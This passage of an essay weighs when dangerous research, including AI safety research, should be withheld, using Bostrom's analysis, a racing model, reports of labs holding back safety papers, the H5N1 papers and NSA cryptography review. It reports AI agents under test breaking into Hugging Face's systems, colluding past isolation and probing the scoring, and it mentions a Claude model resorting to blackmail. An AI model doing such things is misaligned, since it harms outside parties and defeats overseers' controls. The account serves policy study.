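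Researchers may be wrong about how close their rivals are to the same discovery, though they often cite those rivals as a reason not to withhold it. In early 1939, Joliot's team and Fermi both believed that physicists everywhere were looking for the neutrons released by fission, but Weart found that only their two groups were doing that kind of experiment. By April, when Joliot decided to publish the number of neutrons, Fermi's group was holding back its papers and asking him to do the same.

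Withholding a discovery can delay its publication even if someone else would eventually make it. Suppose that each rival laboratory would take five years on average to find and publish the result, and that each works independently with a chance of success that stays constant over time. Withholding the result would then delay publication by an average of five years if there were one rival, but by only six months if there were ten. The argument that withholding is pointless because others will make the discovery anyway is therefore stronger in fields with more competing laboratories.

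The argument also weakens the case for publishing. If someone else will release the same finding in six months, publishing it now brings both the benefits and the harm forward by only six months. The choice then depends on whether attackers or defenders would make better use of those months.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply to the argument that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This advice is harder to use when some of the field will ignore the answer. An American company might want every developer to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, but if a foreign competitor releases an equivalent model next month, the company's restraint achieves little. The company could still withhold its model for as long as the others do. Szilard's 1939 proposal worked this way, since the Columbia group asked whether Joliot would wait and published when he would not.

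Szilard and Breit also tried to reduce what physicists would lose by delaying publication. The date on which a journal received a paper would protect its authors' claim to the discovery, and Breit promised eventual publication with an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who were not yet well known. It is fairly easy to tell when a laboratory breaks such an agreement by publishing, but much harder to catch one that secretly passes its results to an ally or uses them itself.

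## What secrecy does to safety work in AI companies

An AI company that keeps its research secret may slow down rivals who would use it to build more dangerous models. But secrecy may also keep those rivals from making their models safer. Which effect matters more depends partly on what the company keeps secret.

In his 2017 paper on openness in AI, Bostrom considered several kinds of information separately. He was mainly concerned with AI far more capable than people, and asked how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is essentially the alignment problem that MIRI worked on. The political problem is how to get the people who control such a system to use it for the common good. His conclusions were tentative:

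| What a company is open about | Effects Bostrom expected | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful technology spreads, but more competitors get close to the leader | Good in the near term, possibly harmful once very advanced AI is near |
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders can help, and other developers can use the results | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare, but the race may intensify | Mixed |
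| Goals, values and governance | Rivals trust one another more, and projects with widely shared aims gain support | Generally good |

### How openness can tighten a race

If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More developers can then build systems nearly as good as the best one, and Bostrom thought this could make the leading developer less careful.

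Suppose the final safety work on a new system takes six months and can begin only when the rest is finished. A company with a nine-month lead can do the work and still be first, but a company with a three-month lead has to skip it or fall behind. In 2026, closed models led open-weight ones by about six months.

A safe system may also perform worse than an unsafe one. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower, which a company could use without being overtaken only if nobody else was close behind. The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more developers approach the frontier, because any one of them can go ahead without adequate safeguards.

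Openness also has advantages for safety. Bostrom thought outside criticism might help safety work more than other work, because developers get clearer feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe. Any groupthink in AI companies would then distort their judgement of safety the most. Outside researchers may also care more about safety than the company does, since everyone benefits from it, though an unusually careful company could care more than they do.

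Some people hope that openness will lead to many AI systems that keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted this, partly because developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw.

He suggested that a project could publish freely while very advanced AI was still far off and stop later. The early publications would have spread widely by then anyway, so they would do little to make the final stage of the race closer. However, a company that can stop sharing at any time cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of its final system. Such a promise would be valuable because rivals who expect to benefit from someone else's success have less reason to put speed before safety.

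Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct the code from them. She also suggested publishing the code that specifies a system's goal, but not the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check the goal without being able to copy the system. This would work less well for today's language models, which get much of their behaviour from training data rather than from a written goal.

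### A model in which information adds to the danger

Bostrom's mixed verdict on openness about capabilities has some support from game theory. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked whether teams racing to build the first powerful AI take more risk when they know more about one another. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. There are n teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
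2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
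6. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions, so if µ is large, skill matters much more than reducing precautions.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth e × s, so the team gains ε × e × s/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be less safe. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

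e × s / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

When there are two teams and e and µ are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If µ is 2 or more, both teams choose complete safety.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the most capable team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. The second team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. Its own AI would then be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, while the leader's AI is worth (1 − e) × s. Overtaking the leader is not worthwhile if

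s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is greater than e. It takes large risks when it knows that a rival is close behind.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses a safety level of x / (e × n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. The most capable team still wins, which means the winner takes large risks only if all the teams are weak.

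Putting some numbers into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. When enmity between teams is at its maximum, knowing every team's capabilities is at least as dangerous as knowing only one's own. It can be safer when there is less enmity and capability gives little advantage. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the best of many teams is rarely weak.

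The model does not support withholding safety methods, because it assumes that a given amount of safety always reduces performance by the same amount. A published method might let every team take precautions with less loss of performance. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

Even the result about capabilities depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

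exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, but 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a technology race is less dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless luck has little effect on who wins. States that learn they are close together cut back on safety, but states that learn they are far apart compete less, and the second effect is larger when luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Einstein, who later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

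The two models therefore disagree about publishing progress mainly because they treat luck differently. AI companies have often overtaken one another, so small leads have not been decisive so far. That could change if the leading company's AI began to speed up its own research. Companies that sell their AI models can't hide most of what those models can do.

### What is known about withheld safety research

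In 2017 Bostrom expected safety work to be "relatively open in any case", but several reports now describe AI companies keeping some of it to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, brings many of these reports together. Its author, then taking part in an AI safety research programme, searched for accounts of publication policies and questioned current and former employees.

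The author was confident that leading companies kept some safety research internal, but much less confident about why. The evidence is a few personal accounts, some anonymous, and none shows how much research went unpublished or how important it was. The essay suggests tracking how often companies publish safety papers compared with other papers. That would be better evidence of a change, though it would not reveal what the unpublished papers contained.

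People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of how openly it publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was not published and that it should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that it had published most of its research on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to this risk.

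These accounts may all be accurate. French-Owen described all of OpenAI's safety work, most of which dealt with practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, while Gao described only work on extreme risks. Gao also said he was unusually willing to ignore pressure, and that colleagues had probably been blocked even though he had not. A former policy researcher said that publishing had come to require more approvals, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

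Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for highly capable AI, was not the first person there to face problems over research he wanted to publish.

Two Anthropic employees described their company more favourably. One said in late 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Because both were describing their own employer, an outsider would want some way to check their claims.

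The most detailed report about Google DeepMind came from the Financial Times in April 2025. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said stricter vetting had made it harder to publish and that the company wanted to protect its lead. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that the rules placed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals.

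Some of the research that DeepMind reportedly held back was unflattering rather than valuable to competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The reporting covers AI research in general, so it does not show how much safety research DeepMind withheld. DeepMind also published a roughly 100-page report on its approach to the safety of highly capable AI. Still, many studies of a model's weaknesses are safety studies, and publication restrictions like these could delay them.

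### Four reasons for not publishing

The essay gives several reasons why a company might leave safety research unpublished, besides protecting its profits, which people sometimes assume must be the motive. According to the essay, lack of time and the small size of many improvements probably account for most of the unpublished work.

Some results are hazardous to publish. A description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model. The researcher Alex Turner has argued that training a model on text about AI systems misbehaving might make it more likely to misbehave. That would be a reason to keep some research out of the public text that developers use for training, although Turner did not think pessimists about AI should stop sharing their opinions.

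A company may also have a commercial reason to keep its safety research secret. Businesses want reliable models, so a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks is worth money. If governments introduced stricter safety laws, a company that already knew how to comply would have an advantage over its competitors.

One reader of the essay doubted that this reasoning applied to catastrophes. Because the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone, a customer who chooses a safer supplier gets only a tiny share of the benefit. The reader therefore expected customers to pay for protection against everyday failures but hardly at all for protection against extinction. The author replied that the two risks are hard to separate. A model that secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks costs the customer money and may also be a warning of something more dangerous.

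Companies also have a reputational reason to stay silent. If a company publishes a problem it can't solve, critics may ask why it is still selling the model. If it publishes a solution it can't afford to use, they may ask why it hasn't adopted it. Another reader remembered many articles vilifying Claude after Anthropic reported that the model had resorted to blackmail, and thought Anthropic was being punished for its openness.

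Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings on the economic effects of AI, and that at least two employees had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less acting as the company's advocate. The same managers may also worry about bad publicity from safety research, but this example is not evidence about that research.

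Finally, writing a good paper takes time. Researchers who have made a model slightly safer by combining known methods may not think the result is worth a paper, although many such improvements could add up. Urgent work for the next release can also leave them little time to write. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

Outsiders could sometimes tell these reasons apart by offering a company ways to share its findings without publishing a full paper. A company worried about misuse should be willing to share them in confidence with other companies' safety staff, as Horvitz's team did with the DNA companies. A company short of time could release rough notes. A company worried about its reputation might tell its rivals but not the public. A company that refuses all of these offers is more likely to be protecting a commercial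 advantage, though it may not trust its rivals to keep the information safe.

When an AI company doesn't publish its safety research, other companies may spend months repeating it. Independent researchers have to guess what companies have already done, so they may also repeat the work, or neglect an obvious problem because they wrongly assume a company is working on it.

The essay says this duplication may have one benefit. A company that can't copy its rivals' safety research needs its own safety team, whose members may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully. But this assumes that the least careful companies would hire such a team instead of going without.

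### What happened to crash data

The closest evidence on commercial secrecy about safety comes from self-driving cars. Companies that develop them seldom share crash data, although it could help competitors prevent similar crashes. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people working at these companies to find out why. The essay on closed-door research describes the study.

The interviewees regarded knowledge about safety as private property that gave their company an advantage, rather than as public knowledge. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. Some also worried that the way a company collects, stores and labels its data would reveal how it designs its machine learning models. One interviewee complained that many self-driving cars were driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over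 and over.

Interviews are a good way to learn how people explain their company's secrecy, but they can't show how many crashes more sharing would have prevented. The comparison with AI models is also imperfect. A company has to show that its self-driving cars are safe before it can put them on the road, so safety research leads directly to sales. AI companies have mostly released models without having to pass such a test, so they probably have a weaker commercial reason to keep safety research secret. That reason would become stronger if governments required proof of safety.

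Sandhaus and colleagues suggested using universities as trusted intermediaries and paying part of companies' data collection costs. They also proposed tiered sharing, in which companies would release knowledge essential to safety but could keep details that mattered only for competition. For AI, somebody would have to decide which details belong in which tier, which is hard when the same method matters for both safety and competition.

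Car companies have also hidden known faults. General Motors knew that a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine of a moving car and disable its airbags. It recalled the cars about ten years later and eventually paid compensation for 124 deaths. When a company hides a fault, its customers can't protect themselves, but its rivals are no worse off than before if it keeps a safety method to itself. An AI company's failed safety tests may therefore be more important to disclose than its best safety techniques.

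### When safety research makes models more capable

Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was good if it didn't reveal too much else. This suggests a simple rule for AI companies: publish safety research and withhold capabilities research. The rule is hard to follow because some research concerns both safety and capabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers and choose the better one. They train a second model to predict these choices, and train the original model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers intended this to make AI do what people want. A developer can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

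The same training makes a model much more useful. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. After training on human feedback, it usually answers. According to the essay, this helped make chatbots possible, which brought AI companies revenue and led to more capabilities research.

It is hard to say whether publishing the method made AI safer overall, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Without the publication, companies might have sold models that were harder to control, or found another way to make them useful. They might also have taken longer to build a successful chatbot, leaving more time for other safety research.

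Other safety methods have the same problem. Another reader of the essay pointed out that much of the companies' safety research concerns scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check themselves. Better supervision can also improve training, so a company may not want to share these methods with competitors. Research into how a model works internally can likewise show developers how to make it more efficient.

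One way to judge whether to publish a safety method that also improves capabilities is to ask whether publication would speed up safety work more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need 36 months to prepare for a dangerous capability that will arrive in 40, which leaves four months to spare. If publishing the method saves three months of safety work but brings the capability forward by five, only two months are left. If it saves six months of safety work and brings the capability forward by two, eight months are left. Publishing a safety method can therefore do harm, but it can still be worthwhile even when the method also improves capabilities.

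In practice nobody knows these numbers, and a company has a stake in the answer. It could use danger as an excuse for commercial secrecy, or present ordinary product research as a contribution to safety. A law requiring companies to publish safety research could lead them to call it something else or do less of it.

Companies can avoid some of the difficulty by separating findings from methods. If a company reports that a model deceives its users in certain situations, other developers learn what to test for but not how to train a better model. Companies could therefore share test results widely and training methods more selectively. They may still have to withhold results that reveal a weakness in a model's safeguards until the weakness is fixed.

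### Bringing in outsiders without publishing

Companies can also share information with one another. In 2023 several of them set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant partly to share information about AI safety. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability, including models' ability to act on their own.

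An agreement like this could help with the reputation problem, since a company can warn its rivals without alarming its customers. Whether it helps with withheld safety methods is less clear. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the public description mentioned threats but did not appear to commit companies to share ways to deal with them. The full text was not public, so outsiders couldn't tell how binding it was. A reader added that industry bodies range from powerful, independent organisations to low-effort publicity, and asked about the forum's staff, budget and achievements. Nobody had fully answered when the essay's author later conceded that the forum's effectiveness should have been checked before the essay recommended supporting it.

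Some information also spreads without any agreement. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", probably because researchers at different companies know one another. Information spread this way may help companies in the same city, but it is much less likely to reach developers in China.

Independent investigators can tell the public things that would stay private under an agreement between companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their computer security skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

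On 26 August OpenAI published its report, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

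These details matter to other developers, who may also be relying on isolation to stop their agents from working together. METR could hardly have counted the messages without access to OpenAI's records, so the count is a good example of what outsiders can learn without a company publishing its models or code. It is harder to say what METR found that OpenAI would not have reported. The reports came out on the same day, and OpenAI may have disclosed more because it knew that others were about to publish. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to cooperate because the attack was already public, and an internal failure that harmed nobody outside the company would create much less.

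Outside evaluators with permanent access to AI companies could find problems before they become public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

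No embedded evaluator seems to have published findings by early October, less than a month after the pledges, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept their word. When evaluators start work, it will matter whether they can see unreleased models and unpublished safety research, and whether they can report a problem without the company's approval.

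## Who should decide what is withheld?

People who agree that a finding is dangerous can still disagree about who should decide whether to publish it. The possible decision-makers differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and whom they answer to. For example, letting an evaluator report a problem without an AI company's approval would give the company less control over what is published.

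| Who decides | What they know | What they may gain or lose | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The finding in detail, but often little about likely attackers | Credit for publishing first | Colleagues, employers and funders |
| Employers | The finding and its commercial value | Profit from secrecy, or prestige from publication | Owners, customers and courts |
| Journals and conferences | The manuscript and similar work | Prestige from printing important results | Readers and the research community |
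| Peers | How easily others could repeat the work | They may be the authors' rivals, or do similar research themselves | Mostly nobody |
| Governments | Intelligence about attackers, and sometimes secret research | Blame for an attack, or exclusive use of the knowledge | Voters and courts, who may not see the evidence |

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when the least worried person can decide for everybody, there are too many harmful releases, even if everyone cares only about the common good. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

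In their model, N people each estimate the value of releasing something that is in fact harmful. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a person who gets a positive number goes ahead. If each person has a probability p of making this mistake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that the same piece of harmful information is safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

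The result changes if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten always followed the same adviser, the chance of a release would be only 10 percent. If they all followed the adviser half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38 percent. Real laboratories' judgments are probably partly correlated, since their staff read the same papers and hear the same arguments.

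Shared mistakes are a disadvantage, however, if the laboratories vote. When ten laboratories judge independently, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. When they all follow one adviser, the vote is wrong whenever the adviser is, which is 10 percent of the time. Independent judgement is therefore very useful when the laboratories decide together, although it is dangerous when each can act alone.

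The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a useful publication. If ten people must approve a paper and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will block it, and with four approvers the chance is still 34 percent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have complained that papers need more approvals than before, and each extra approver makes a mistaken refusal more likely. Cautious companies in a field can block useful papers while a careless one releases something harmful.

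### Deferring to others

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe several ways to do so. The simplest is to share evidence and try to agree. Someone who can't consult the others can require a larger expected benefit before publishing, because being the only person in favour suggests they have overestimated it. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to publish should do so if they estimate the value to be above zero. If two people could publish, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, and if four could, each should require at least 1.

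People can also keep their own opinion but follow the group's decision, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might vote, or its members might each imagine how a vote would go. Connor Leahy did something similar when he kept his copy of GPT-2 private out of respect for OpenAI's caution, though he doubted the model was very dangerous.

Voters deciding whether to withhold dangerous knowledge need to know what they are voting on, and telling them may itself disclose what some want withheld. A vote also helps only if everyone who could publish accepts the result. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and decided to publish an explanation, because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy out of public debate. Bostrom and colleagues cite this example because only four governments were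 thought to have the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. The US government obtained a court order against the article, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

One objection is that deferring to the group would have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. They also suspect that people more readily remember lone dissenters who were right than those who did damage. They concede that deference would make matters worse in a field whose members are already too reluctant to act alone.

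### The bird flu papers

In the autumn of 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had submitted the other to *Nature*. The board could recommend changes but could not order them.

In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. Members of the board called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences and judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude". They still wanted the main result known, because scientists had been unsure whether the virus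 could ever spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare.

The US health department accepted the recommendation and began working on a secure way to give the missing details to people who needed them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people to discuss the papers. They included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. The group concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what the authors had removed. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

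The board's first recommendation therefore depended on a form of vetted access that did not yet exist. Horvitz's team avoided this problem in 2025 by arranging for a nonprofit to control the sensitive material before *Science* published the paper.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. The authors had revised their papers by then, and the members heard unpublished data about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

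NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They expected the findings to improve surveillance of the virus, and feared that withholding them would damage the international cooperation that surveillance depended on. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the results, and worried that health officials might concentrate on the laboratory's mutations and miss more important ones in nature. Both groups had read the same papers and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed on the basic question of whether the information would help an attacker.

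They also disagreed about why the board had changed its mind. Kawaoka thought its members had come to understand the public health benefits better (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" (*NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, from CIDRAP, the research centre Osterholm directs). The official responsible denied the charge and said Osterholm had misunderstood the meeting's purpose, which was to judge the revised papers rather than reconsider the board's advice on the originals (CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*).

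The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and its staff organised the meeting held to judge whether the results were safe to publish. None of this proves that the meeting was biased, but an office with no stake in the research would have been easier to trust.

The health secretary accepted the new advice in April, which settled the matter for the US government. But Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, and the Dutch government treated sending his paper to a foreign journal as an export that needed a licence. NPR's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reported that the international experts at the board's March meeting could read the papers only under special licences from both governments, and had to return their copies. Fouchier planned to submit his paper without a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish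 H5N1 study* (2012), but he obtained one later in April. *Science* published the paper in June.

A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, as CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Two governments with different laws could each delay the same paper, which is the blocking version of the unilateralist's curse.

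### Deciding before the experiment

NSABB itself thought it had become involved too late. It recommended that reviewers look for dangers early in a project, well before there is a manuscript. US policy has since moved in this direction.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an executive order on dangerous biological research. The previous administration's 2024 policy was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. They approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, and released it on 28 July.

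Projects that might fall under the new policy's ban on funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" go through several judges:

1. The lead researcher assesses the project and confirms the assessment in writing.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five expert members and no conflicts of interest, weighs the risks and benefits.
3. A single national review body examines the project and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
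4. The agency that would pay for the research decides.

Under this arrangement, the researcher, who knows the most about the work and has the most to gain from it, first declares whether the project is covered. As a check, the national body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is not covered. Researchers who make false declarations can lose their funding, so some will probably report harmless projects to be safe.

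The policy deals much less with publication. ASPR says it is not meant to hinder researchers from publishing basic or applied research. Journals "could consider" reviewing papers on potentially dangerous work more strictly, but they don't have to. Authors must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks them to identify such work. A funding agency can require a risk management plan, which may include warning a publisher before submitting a manuscript. Institutions are to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

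The larger effect on publication is likely to be indirect, because researchers cannot publish experiments that were never funded. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this kind of research, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). If he is right, a US agency would now refuse to fund them, so a board would have no paper to review and the public would never learn what the experiments would have found.

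The funding ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money must report such work each year. It also does not cover purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. Horvitz's team redesigned toxins only on a computer, so their study would probably have been allowed.

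Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who want tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make the rules less clear. The policy's drafters deliberately replaced a list of covered research with a judgement about risk. A judgement can cover new dangers that a list would miss, but it is harder to follow and gives more power to whoever makes it. The policy called for agencies to set up the national review body by 18 October 2026. The suspension of potentially dangerous projects that began with the executive order continues until that body and the agencies' detailed guidance are in place.

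### Codebreakers and academics

The NSA, the US codebreaking agency, tried to influence the publication of cryptography research without a clear power to forbid it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA had conflicting interests in such work, because better codes would help it protect American communications but make foreign ones harder to read.

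In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members might violate arms export rules by publishing or presenting research on cryptography. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency said it had not asked him to. That October, on the advice of Stanford's lawyer, Hellman presented two of his students' papers at a conference himself, because the university could more easily defend a professor than a student.

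In 1978 the government went further and placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The order barred him from disclosing his invention. The government lifted it within a few months after his university protested.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, feared that open research would make foreign codes harder to break and wanted some control over publication. After public criticism he also sought an agreement with the researchers. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group that included Hellman, Davida and an NSA lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold a paper. Authors could take a disagreement to an advisory committee and could still publish regardless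 of its conclusion. Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would harm research and that the public needed strong codes to protect its privacy.

Many researchers sent in their papers, and the NSA objected to few of them. The research may have been mostly harmless to the agency, or people with more troublesome results may not have submitted them. Authors also often had to take the NSA's objections on trust, because explaining why a paper was dangerous might have required the agency to reveal which codes it could break. This weakness is hard to remove from such a scheme.

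In 1989, in a similar review outside the academic scheme, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Copies had already gone to reviewers, and the programmer John Gilmore obtained one and ended the secrecy by deciding on his own to post it on the internet.

In hindsight, the researchers' independence looks valuable, because people now rely on public cryptography whenever they shop or bank online. A government with full control over publication might have delayed it for years. The public can see these benefits, but much of the harm to the NSA, which could no longer read some foreign messages, remains secret. The case supports giving authors the final decision when the knowledge has large defensive uses. It is weaker evidence for doing so with pathogen research, which has fewer such uses.

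### How AI researchers have tried to govern themselves

AI researchers have no equivalent of the NSABB. Shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, the company and the Partnership on AI invited researchers to a dinner to try out what such a board might do. The guests acted as a review panel at an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a powerful new system, such as one that generates video or finds software flaws.

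Afterwards the organisers surveyed 20 AI researchers. One group thought openness was still the best norm in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, called the sample unscientific and did not report the size of each group. The respondents did agree that if the field restricted publication, it should use common standards instead of letting each organisation invent its own.

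The Partnership on AI later made six nonbinding recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It encouraged researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work, leaders to review risks earlier in a project, and conferences to consider those risks in peer review.

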